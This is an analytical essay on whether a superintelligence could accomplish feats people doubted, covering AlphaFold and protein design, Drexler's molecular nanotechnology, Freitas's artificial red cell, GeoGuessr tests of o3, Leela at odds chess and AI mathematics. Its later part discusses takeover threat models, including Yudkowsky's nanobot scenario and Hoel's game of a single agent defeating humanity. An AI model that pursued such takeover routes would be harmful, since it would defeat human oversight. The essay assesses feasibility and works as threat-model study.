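The LessWrong critic of Yudkowsky's reasoning thought evolution's success was weak evidence that folding is easy. The critic argues that AlphaFold succeeded because life uses a tiny and very regular set of sequences, built from a few thousand families of folds. Evolution selected these sequences over billions of years, scientists measured them for decades, and AlphaFold then learned to fill in the gaps between known examples.

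In the critic's view, this means nobody has solved the general problem. The critic compares the trained network to an ordinary algorithm with a huge amount of "advice", which is computer scientists' term for information prepared in advance for an algorithm. The critic agrees that AlphaFold's success was unsurprising, but thinks Yudkowsky gave the wrong reason. The critic argues that it was unsurprising because evolved proteins are a special case with plenty of data, and that any program specialised to them is bound to fail on other sequences.

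The first part of this is well supported. We know of billions of protein sequences, a tiny fraction of the about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences of 100 amino acids. The prediction failures also mostly fit the claim. Predictions tend to be worse for antibodies, which lack a shared evolutionary history with their targets, and for RNA, for which there is little data.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) also shows how much the databases help. It tested how well 12 coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) could predict structures from CASP16 within a time limit and without other neural networks. With access to databases of sequences and structures, the best agent averaged 56.9. Without them it scored 24.1, barely better than random. So even some of the most capable AI systems of late 2026 couldn't predict protein structures in a limited time just by thinking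 about physics and writing code.

However, the same experiment suggests that AlphaFold does more than copy from similar structures. When a search of the databases found no similar structure, AlphaFold 3 scored more than twice as high as the agents. Most scientific theories are also used to fill in gaps between examples, and this is useful when the gaps are this large.

Such programs may work on many unfamiliar sequences even without a guarantee that they will, so the claim that they are bound to fail is too strong. The best way to test this is to try them on proteins that never evolved.

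Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues in Baker's group published such a test in 2021. They started with random sequences, for which a prediction network gave no clear structure, and changed them one amino acid at a time until the network predicted a well-defined one. The resulting sequences were unlike those of natural proteins. The team made 129 of these proteins in bacteria, and 27 were stable single chains whose general structural make-up matched the predictions. The three structures they measured in detail also matched closely.

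The binding proteins from 2026 are a larger but less direct test. They also have no ancestors, and Wilke quotes the testing company's report that about 95% of Anthropic's designs could be produced in cells. A protein that binds where its designer intended probably has something like the intended shape, though a binding test doesn't measure shape. One of the targets, BBF-14, was itself a designed protein that doesn't exist in nature. The models found only three binders for it, all fairly weak. But they did even worse on a natural bacterial protein, with no confirmed binders in 90 attempts, so being unnatural isn't the only thing that makes a target hard.

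Structure prediction therefore works far beyond naturally evolved sequences. But designers choose sequences whose structures their programs predict with high confidence, so these tests don't show that it works for sequences in general. Most random sequences probably don't have a single shape to predict.

This supports Yudkowsky's argument about design but weakens his more general argument. A designer needs only some sequences whose folding is predictable, and many exist outside nature. But the critic is right that we can't conclude the problem is easy just because evolution solved it. We also have to consider what else the solution needed, and AlphaFold 2 needed about 100,000 measured structures. A superintelligence might have needed far fewer, but AlphaFold gives no evidence of that.

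### Who was right

The belief that structure prediction was intractable turned out to be wrong for single proteins. AlphaFold 2 can't hold a conversation or plan an experiment, so the solution came from a system far below superintelligence. The NP-hardness proofs are still correct, but people were wrong to conclude from them that prediction would fail.

The researcher who argued in 2012 that an AI would need decades or centuries to simulate the building of a self-copying machine also has a weaker case now. The argument assumed that the AI would have to simulate the atoms, but that assumption was false for predicting the shapes of proteins. It may still be true for predicting how thousands of proteins interact, where there is nothing like the Protein Data Bank to learn from. Nobody has yet tested the researcher's main claim, that an AI can't work out how to build nanorobots from existing knowledge.

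Yudkowsky was right to expect that a superintelligence could predict protein structures. He could have made a stronger claim, because AlphaFold 2 succeeded with most natural proteins, not only specially chosen ones. The people who called this incredibly unlikely were wrong, if they meant structure prediction.

His 2008 scenario starts with a harder problem, designing proteins that work together. In 2021 he said this problem was still unsolved, which was why we didn't already have general molecular machinery made from proteins. Researchers have since become good at designing binding proteins and are getting better at designing enzymes. They have partly achieved the scenario's first step, but they haven't built the machine it describes that builds better machines.

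Suppose a machine needs five new proteins and, at current success rates, each has an independent 27% chance of doing its job. The chance that all five work on the first attempt is about 0.14%. A designer who can test 30 versions of each and keep the best is very likely to get all five, unless one of the jobs is especially hard. But the scenario in which someone just mixes the vials has no testing step. An AI that was right 90% of the time would have a 59% chance of getting all five without testing. A superintelligence might be that good, but no current system is close for proteins designed from scratch.

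Yudkowsky also recalled that structure prediction had seemed to him the hardest or least likely step on the path to molecular machines. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has built such machines. Either another step is harder than he thought, or the remaining steps also need a great deal of work, or perhaps they need an AI much more capable than ours. We can't tell which from the evidence, but it does suggest that solving the step that looks hardest need not make the rest feasible.

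### How much one success can show

By about 2020, computers could predict protein structures reliably. In 2019 somebody could have argued that they never would, because the number of possible shapes is astronomical, the general problem is NP-hard, and excellent scientists had been trying for 50 years. All three reasons were true, so anyone who uses the same kind of argument to rule out another feat has to explain why it works this time.

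The difficulty of protein folding was still a good reason to expect slow progress, and progress was slow for decades. AlQuraishi, who knew the field as well as almost anyone, never said the problem was impossible, but he expected it to be solved nearly a decade later than it was.

One success chosen in hindsight, though, is very weak evidence of how often doubted feats turn out to be achievable. Suppose one person thinks 5% of them are and another thinks 50%. If they choose a doubted feat at random and it succeeds, the result favours the second person by ten to one. But if they search 100 doubted feats for one that succeeded, finding it barely favours either person, because even at 5% there is a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

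Protein folding is somewhere between these cases. Yudkowsky chose it in advance, in 2008, which makes it better evidence than an example found afterwards. But he gave no probability or date, and the feat he described was designing proteins rather than predicting their structures. It also wasn't a random choice from the feats that people doubt, because cells were already folding proteins in seconds and people already knew that physics allowed it.

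Researchers also had about 100,000 worked examples and a contest every two years that measured their progress. A feat might still be achievable without any of these advantages, but AlphaFold's success is little reason to think so.

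## Molecular machines: permitted by physics, not yet built

Unlike protein folding, the microscopic factory of diamond-like material has no working example in nature and no large set of measurements to learn from. Nobody has built one, and nobody has shown that it is impossible. People who argue about it often mix up three claims:

- The machine can exist, meaning that some arrangement of atoms would work as the factory is supposed to.
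- A superintelligence could build it eventually, starting from today's laboratories.
- A superintelligence could build it quickly, with little or no experiment.

If the machine can't exist, all three claims are false. Even if it can, a superintelligence might need decades to build it, or might never succeed.

Something similar certainly can exist. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the resources to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that algae are solar-powered machines about a micron wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. They treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution has trouble reaching any design that needs several changes at once, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. These are good reasons to think that better machines than algae are possible, but algae are not evidence that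 anyone could build such a machine out of diamond.

### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about molecular machines since 1981, calls his method exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory engineers design a product to learn what a future factory could make, whereas ordinary engineers design one in order to make it. Exploratory engineers use only known physics and make pessimistic assumptions wherever they are unsure. If the design would still work, at least that much performance is possible, even if nobody knows how to build it. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler describing this as studying "the timeless implications of known physical law".

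His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out in 1903 how fast a rocket can go:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

Escaping the Earth requires a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 13 times as much full as empty. That is hard but possible, and easier if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. With gunpowder, which gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would be about 73,000. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), people understood the physics of rockets well in the early 20th century but lacked the engineering and metalworking skills to build large ones.

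The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). His positive result has held up better than his negative one. Chemists later developed solid fuels with more than twice the exhaust speed of gunpowder, and in 1961 a rocket that burned only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit.

Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed in 1945 that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and television around the world. At the right height, a satellite takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same spot. The first such satellite reached orbit about 19 years later. Clarke expected the satellites to be space stations with crews, but his argument didn't depend on that.

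Richard Feynman made a similar estimate about storage in 1959. He calculated that all the books in the world contained about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and allowed 100 atoms for each bit. The resulting 10<sup>17</sup> atoms would fit in a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. He knew 100 atoms would be enough because DNA uses only about 50 per bit.

A two-terabyte microSD card, including its casing, holds about five million times fewer bits than the same volume of Feynman's cubes, so Yudkowsky and Soares are too generous in thinking that today's memory cards come within a factor of a thousand or so of his figure. In 2012 George Church and colleagues came much closer, storing a book in DNA at about a hundredth of Feynman's density. Feynman was probably right about what physics allows, but after 67 years nobody sells storage anywhere near his density.

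These are three successes, and nobody has a list of the failures. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make a point, and that the record might look "far less rosy" if it included the failed attempts. It is also hard to say what would count as a failure. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill calculated that people could build space colonies several kilometres across. Nobody has built one, but that doesn't show his calculations were wrong.

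### What Nanosystems argues

Drexler's main technical work is *Nanosystems* (1992). His earlier book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), was more speculative. He said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* that the case in *Nanosystems* is more conservative and covers a smaller range of machines.

Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposes mechanosynthesis, in which tiny machines bring reactive molecules together at the right place and angle. If a conveyor carries molecules one nanometre apart at ten centimetres per second, it can perform 100 million reactions per second. Huge numbers of these devices would make small parts, and larger devices would join them. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a desktop version that would turn a simple fuel such as natural gas or propane into diamond-like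 products.

Many of the book's designs are deliberately poor. Its computers use sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale. Four years later Drexler and Ralph Merkle analysed a less cautious design and estimated that it would release 10,000 times less heat per operation. The book also sketches a robot arm with millions of atoms, but a later design needed only 2,596.

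The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a robot's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers and instead guide whole molecules into reactions, somewhat as enzymes do. He also told Open Philanthropy that critics like Smalley had attacked a "universal assembler" able to make anything, which he had never proposed. Smalley's argument therefore rules out one kind of machine, but not the kind described in *Nanosystems*.

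*Grey goo is unlikely* raises further physical objections to self-copying machines that would outdo living cells. Such a machine couldn't melt its building material as a 3D printer does, because large temperature differences don't last at that scale. A machine containing rare elements would struggle to find enough of them to copy itself, just as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae. These constraints are real, but Drexler's machines don't need to melt anything, and they mostly use common elements such as carbon and hydrogen.

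In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It recommended experiments to find out. *Nanosystems* therefore makes a serious case that the machines can exist but does not prove it.

### An artificial red blood cell

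Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell is a good example of how far such a calculation can go. The micron-wide sphere would have separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. Rotors would load oxygen in the lungs and release it in the rest of the body.

Freitas (2002), in *Respirocytes*, designs the tanks to operate at 1,000 atmospheres. He takes 100,000 atmospheres as a conservative limit on the stress in a diamond wall, which he says gives the tanks a 100-fold safety margin against bursting.

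But the stress in the wall of a tank is usually much higher than the pressure of the gas inside. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, does this calculation for a thin spherical tank:

maximum pressure = 2 × allowed stress × wall thickness / radius

For a tank with a radius of 1,000 nanometres and a wall 5 nanometres thick, the maximum pressure is 2 × 100,000 × 5 / 1,000, or 1,000 atmospheres. This maximum is based on a conservative limit for stress in the wall, and flawless diamond would survive about five times as much stress.

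Thicker walls can hold more pressure. The artificial cell contains 18 billion structural atoms. If they were all carbon and formed a single outer wall, it would be about 35 nanometres thick and could hold roughly 15,000 atmospheres at the conservative limit. So the design can have a comfortable margin, but a margin of 100 is too high. Researchers have trapped gas at about 1,300 atmospheres inside carbon nanotubes, which gives some experimental support for storing gas this way.

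Freitas shows that compressing a gas beyond 1,000 atmospheres packs in relatively few extra molecules, because they begin to run out of room. Even at 1,000 atmospheres, the ideal gas law predicts that the oxygen tank, with a volume of about 0.12 cubic microns, would hold 2.8 billion molecules, while Freitas's more realistic figure is 1.5 billion.

A natural red cell, by comparison, has 270 million haemoglobin molecules, each carrying up to four oxygen molecules. Freitas says only a quarter of this oxygen reaches the tissues, while the artificial cell can release everything it holds.

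| | Natural red cell | Artificial red cell |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 90 cubic microns | 0.52 cubic microns |
| Oxygen molecules held | 1.08 billion | 1.51 billion |
| Held per cubic micron | 12 million | 2.9 billion |
| Delivered per cubic micron | 3 million | 2.9 billion |

The artificial cell holds about 240 times as much oxygen per unit of volume. Freitas's figure of 236 is close to this, but he describes it as the ratio of oxygen delivered, which is nearly 1,000 by his own numbers. He calculates that a person could hold their breath for 3.8 hours with a litre of fluid containing these cells in their blood.

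The calculation leaves out how to make the cell. Somebody would have to put 18 billion atoms in the right places, and nobody has made even one of the rotors, each of which needs about 100,000 atoms. The design also has gaps. Diamond can burn in compressed oxygen, so Freitas lines the tanks with corundum, the mineral in sapphires, but he reports that by 1998 nobody had done a computer study of the boundary between diamond and corundum. He also had only preliminary tests suggesting that the body would tolerate a diamond surface.

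This is strong evidence that a microscopic diamond tank could hold oxygen at high pressure. It is weaker evidence that the whole cell would work, because the rotors, sensors and computers all have to work too. It gives almost no indication of when anyone could build one. In 2001 Freitas thought machines of this kind might become possible in 10 to 30 years. *Safe Bloodstream Concentration Limits for Microscale Nanorobots* (Freitas, 2025) calculates how many of them a patient's blood could safely contain, though nobody yet knows how to build them.

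### Two carbon atoms on a diamond surface

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle tried to get experiments started by setting up the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes how the project got stuck on the first step, putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

A tool this small has to hold atoms by bonding to them chemically and release them by breaking the bonds, because it can't grip them. In the team's calculations, the pair of atoms attached to the surface easily, lowering the energy by about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which the tool's motion could supply. But the pair tended to come away with the tool, because the system had less energy that way than with the pair left on the surface. In simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times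 out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time.

A later paper used more advanced simulations and reported that the germanium tool always worked. titotal thought this very unlikely. A commenter suggested that the earlier calculation had neglected the atoms' vibrations, which might favour the higher-energy outcome. The calculations also showed that two of the tools would fuse if their tips touched, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

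The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface, and without an image nobody can tell whether the atoms have landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and used a tool to flip a mechanical switch on its surface.

The imaging problem is a serious obstacle to building anything, but it isn't evidence that the finished machine would fail. The sticky tools are a deeper problem, since better microscopes wouldn't change the energies involved, but they affect only one design of tool. Titotal guesses that if factories like Drexler's are possible at all, they won't be diamond-like, and there are an enormous number of other materials to try.

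Titotal also doubts that AI could do the work mostly by simulation. Nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for large systems, and a good approximate calculation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Another commenter answered that an AI could wait weeks or even months. That is a reasonable answer if the claim is that a superintelligence could build the factory eventually, but a poor one if the claim is that it could do so quickly.

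### Getting it right the first time

The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the argument about speed most clearly. The poster takes no position on whether the machines are possible, and accepts that an AI might build them one day. The poster argues only that an AI couldn't design a new kind of self-copying machine that works on the first attempt, because no AI, however clever, can learn from data that don't exist, and we don't have enough data about such machines.

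The poster considers several replies and rejects them. Experienced engineers often design electronics that work the first time, but they use parts whose behaviour they already know very well, and nanomachines have no such parts. An AI couldn't simulate everything from the known laws of physics, because simulating a complex machine that way takes far too much computing. Starting from living cells would still require a lot of research to get them to communicate and run software. Experiments on unrelated things wouldn't help much, because most of what the AI needs to know is specific to these machines.

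A commenter added that small errors accumulate. If a machine has 1,000 kinds of parts and the AI has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance that they all work is about one in 23,000.

Yudkowsky replied that this "seems like a style of thought" that would have led someone in 2008 to conclude that a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. Folding also involved a delicate balance of weak forces and many fragile intermediate steps. He thinks such a person would have been even more confident that AI short of superintelligence couldn't predict the shapes of natural proteins, but AlphaFold later predicted them. He would take the argument more seriously from somebody who had predicted AlphaFold and still said a superintelligence couldn't design a few especially predictable molecules for building machines, but he very much doubts that anyone would have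 made that prediction.

This answers the point about simulation well, since AlphaFold didn't have to simulate a protein's atoms. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of measured structures, so the reply is weak on the point about data. The post says a designer needs such data, and nobody has collected them for diamond machinery.

The commenter who raised accumulating errors noted that AlphaFold still makes mistakes and that some problems have no known shortcut. Bitcoin mining, for example, requires trying huge numbers of inputs until one works. The poster added that proteins are an easier case because they are made of standard building blocks with well-known properties.

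Other commenters suggested ways to need less data:

- An AI could use expensive simulations only for a few basic parts, then treat these as components with known behaviour. Chip designers do this when they study a transistor in detail once and use a much simpler model of it in circuits.
- It could test its simulations against existing measurements. How water heats up, for instance, depends on the interactions of a vast number of molecules.
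- It could choose designs that work even if some of its predictions are wrong.

The last idea comes from a long reply quoting Drexler's *Radical Abundance*. Drexler writes that engineers built good bridges long before they could calculate the forces in them, because they made them stronger than necessary. Engineers also can't predict the swirls of water in a pipe, but they can still build a tap that works.

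Spare parts can greatly improve the odds calculated above. If the machine has two different versions of each part and needs only one of each pair to work, its chance of working rises from one in 23,000 to about 90%. But if the AI has misunderstood some chemistry that both versions rely on, both will fail.

Drexler's examples also support the other side. He observes that engineers find the strength of a particular grade of steel by looking it up in a table or pulling a sample in a machine until it breaks, rather than by calculating it. The poster agreed that robust designs exist but thought finding them takes many experiments, as it did for the transistor.

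The commenter who wrote the long reply was much more optimistic than the poster, but wouldn't bet at even odds that a superintelligence could do it without running experiments first. If forced to choose, though, the commenter would say it could. This uncertainty seems to fairly reflect how little anybody knows about the third claim.

### Estimating how long it would take

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI proposed a way to make such arguments more precise. It was responding to forecasts like Ajeya Cotra's that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably invent things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could soon far surpass human experts, but says hardly anyone has worked out how difficult these technologies are.

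Epoch AI wants some researchers to pick one technology, define it exactly, state how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimate how long those AIs would need to develop it. The assumptions should include how fast the AIs think and what physical equipment they can use. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks.

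As an example of such an estimate, suppose human researchers would need 60 years to develop a nanofactory, 48 of them spent thinking and 12 waiting for experiments. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be very different.

| How much faster the AI thinks | Experiments it needs, compared with humans | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | All of them | 12.5 years |
| 10,000 times | All of them | 12 years |
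| 100 times | A tenth | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times | A tenth | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 times | A hundredth | 6 weeks |

Once the AI thinks 100 times faster than people, further speed makes little difference, and progress depends almost entirely on how many experiments it can avoid. The two sides in the forum thread disagree about how many that is. More laboratories would also help, but only with experiments that don't have to wait for earlier results.

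In response to the objection that we can't model a superintelligence, Epoch AI argues that we don't have to. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. This is a sensible use of a lower bound, but if the estimate shows that the expert-level AIs would probably fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, and we would have learned only which abilities it needs.

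### What protein-design AI has changed

Drexler now thinks AI has removed one of the main obstacles. In 1981 he proposed that people would first learn to design proteins and then use them to build molecular machinery. Protein design turned out to be much harder than he had hoped, and he describes the next 40 years as disappointing. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he credits AlphaFold and the new design programs with removing that obstacle.

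In 2015 he had told Open Philanthropy that the path might start with a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules, working in water and accurate to about a nanometre. People would use it to build more capable machines, and eventually factories that work in dry conditions with hard materials. He said that soft machines like the printer are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, while hard ones are easy to design but nobody can make them yet. The new AI programs therefore help most at the beginning.

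Drexler says the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* similarly warns that a climber who glimpses the summit may still be far from it. Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck again and the pace to depend on AI. If he is right, a superintelligence could make progress much faster than we can, but the failed work on diamond suggests that experiments may be a bottleneck too.

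He also considers all this less important than it sounds, and calls the return of nanotechnology "a heads-up, not headline news". He expects more ordinary advances in robotics, manufacturing and automated research to have broadly similar effects.

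## Tests on AI systems in 2025 and 2026

We can't yet test whether a superintelligence could build a microscopic factory, but people have tested existing AI systems on other feats that some doubted were possible. If a system succeeds, a superintelligence with the same resources could do at least as well, but a failure doesn't show that a better system would also fail.

A test tells us most about the doubters if a named person wrote down the doubt beforehand. Few people seem to have done so.

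### Guessing where a photograph comes from

In May 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tested whether an AI could do something that looks like magic in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The post starts with a chimp that climbs a tree and feels safe from humans, but could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence might have strategies as far beyond us as helicopters are beyond the chimp.

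Alexander also gives the sceptics' answer: the step from chimps to humans may have been the only one of its kind. We can't build starships, but we can tell stories about them, so we would not find one incomprehensible if something much smarter than us built it. Perhaps a superintelligence could build many things that we can't, but nothing as far beyond our understanding as a helicopter is beyond a chimp's.

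This answer works better for results than for methods. A medieval householder could easily imagine a cool house in summer, but not an air conditioner.

The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, could name the exact Californian beach in one of her photographs, apparently from little more than sand, surf and a grey sky. Some commenters suspected that it had used location data hidden in the file or stored information about where she lived. Alexander therefore took screenshots of his pictures to remove any hidden data, and flipped them to make them harder to match to images online. The first picture came from Google Street View, and the rest were his own old photographs, which he had never put online.

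| Photograph | Actual location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near the border of Texas and New Mexico | The right region, about 180 km from the spot |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Within 8 km of Gorak Shep (correct) |
| A college dormitory room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
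| A close-up of a brown river | The Mekong in northern Thailand | The Ganges in India |
| Alexander's old house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Some of o3's wrong answers were still quite good. It dated the dormitory photograph to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken it in about 2005. Its fourth guess for the brown river was the Mekong, which was correct. When Alexander added that the picture was from 2008, o3 made the Mekong its first guess, but chose a stretch more than 1,000 kilometres from the right place.

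Alexander concluded that o3 really was that good, but the experience slightly calmed his nerves. It seemed to use clues that humans can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky, and it couldn't place the really impossible pictures. "It's just very, very smart", he wrote. He also wondered whether he was only getting used to something that would have amazed him a few weeks earlier.

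The failures may have different causes. A few blades of grass may look the same in Michigan and Oregon, in which case no mind could tell them apart. But the picture of the house contains much more information than the picture of the plain, and o3 did worse on it, so a better system might well find the house.

Readers who repeated the test got mixed results, which Alexander collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tried ten photographs, and o3 was right or within about three kilometres on four, including photographs of Jerusalem and a resort in Costa Rica. It was more than 3,000 kilometres off on three and placed central Illinois in Japan. The reader thought o3 did best at tourist spots, which would explain the Nepal picture, because many people photograph the trail to Everest.

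Neither article names anyone who had said in advance that an AI couldn't do this. Some people had good reason to expect it, because Stanford students had already built a system that beat a professional player, as the commenter Daniel Kang pointed out. The best AI models were about equal to human professionals on one benchmark, so o3 was probably near the top of the human range, not far above it.

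### Chess without a queen

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to raise a much clearer doubt, arguing that superintelligence has limits. It is an excerpt from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a June 2023 essay that forecast that AI was very unlikely to transform the economy within 20 years. In chess, a stronger player can give odds, which means starting the game without one of their pieces.

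They estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, has a rating of about 3500 and that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Losing the queen should therefore reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. (The standard rating formula predicts that a player with a 1,000-point advantage will score 99.7%.) They concluded that even a superintelligence can't overcome a handicap like a missing queen.

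An early test seemed to support them. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the amateur player titotal describes ten games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which played without its queen. The human lost only one game, by playing safely and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Equal exchanges increase the relative advantage of the side with more pieces. If a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, the human starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the human has 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%.

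But nobody had designed Stockfish to play without a queen. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program, later trained a version for odds games. It learned by playing at knight odds against a program that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new version avoids even exchanges. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, explains that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

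*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports Leela's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Kaufman and Blass (2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*) discuss its games with two other grandmasters. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers a slow chess tournament with prize money.

| Missing piece | Opponent | Time for each human player | Leela's result |
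|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Players with online ratings above 3000 | 1 minute | 338 wins, 50 draws, 58 losses |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
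| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Several times longer | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were wrong about very fast games, since extremely strong players with an extra queen and one minute on the clock scored only 19%. They are probably still right about slow games. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2400 would be evenly matched with Leela at rook odds in slow chess, so a 2500 grandmaster with an extra queen should win easily. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may also be right about AlphaZero itself, because nobody trained it to play at odds.

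They warn in their essay against ruling out a technology without considering versions "you have not yet imagined", but the chess argument covered only a program built for ordinary games.

The online results probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning consistently get bored and stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on. Leela also moves quickly, and many people copy its pace and make more mistakes. The match results aren't skewed by players quitting or changing handicaps, but most of them are also from fast games.

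### Positions that no intelligence can save

Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that some positions are lost however clever the player is. He imagines a superintelligence 100 times smarter than humans in every domain, playing chess with only its king and pawns. Even a poor player would beat it. He thinks that in the computer strategy game StarCraft, making it start 30 seconds late would probably be enough for the best humans to win consistently.

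He is right that such positions exist. Under perfect play, every chess position is either a win for one side or a draw. If a position is lost, the opponent has a winning reply to every move the losing side can make, so no intelligence could save it against an opponent who always found those replies. The starting position without a queen is almost certainly lost in this sense, though nobody has proved it.

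But Leela's opponents don't always find the right reply. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates why this matters with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average against anyone, even an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would beat that opponent, but it would lose to someone who noticed. Similarly, Leela plays moves that a perfect opponent would punish, because humans often fail to.

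Suppose a player has to find a good move in 40 difficult positions, and one mistake loses the game. If she finds it 98% of the time, she has a 45% chance of getting through all 40. If the program can steer the game into harder positions, where she finds it only 95% of the time, her chance falls to 13%. With more time to think, she might find it 99.5% of the time, which would raise her chance to 82%. Real games are more forgiving, since a player with an extra rook can usually survive a small mistake. In the Jerusalem tournament, no human won a game with an accuracy score below 97%.

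The result therefore depends on the player and the time allowed as well as the position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, in games of a few minutes, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded, winning 20 to 14.

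Hoel's example with only a king and pawns is different, because the program has too few pieces left to set many traps. Someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess kept losing to Leela at queen odds and gave up. When Leela started without its knights and bishops, the same person beat it after about nine games. Once few pieces remained, this player could check every move Leela might make. Removing only the queen leaves many more possibilities to check, even though a queen is worth fewer points than two knights and two bishops.

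Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent has to defeat all of humanity. He compares it to a StarCraft game where one side has a single drone and the other has bases across the whole map. He asks how a superintelligence could win if it can't predict next week's weather. Forecasts for next week are already fairly useful, and a plan can work in any weather. The StarCraft comparison is better, because resources matter a lot and a lone agent might well have too few.

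Hoel has shown that some positions defeat any intelligence, but not that our real-world position is one of them. We know that a king and eight pawns will lose in chess because we know all the rules and can list the moves. We don't have such a list for the real world. The starting position may also be different. For example, one of Hoel's readers thought people were more likely to hand over control willingly than to lose a war.

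### Mathematics, with the failures counted

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon. The result didn't necessarily mean that AI would do well at research, because olympiad problems have known answers. The article doesn't name anyone who said that AI wouldn't do well at research.

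By late 2026, AI was doing very well at research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so the rate was at least 68 times the earlier average. The previous record for a single year was four.

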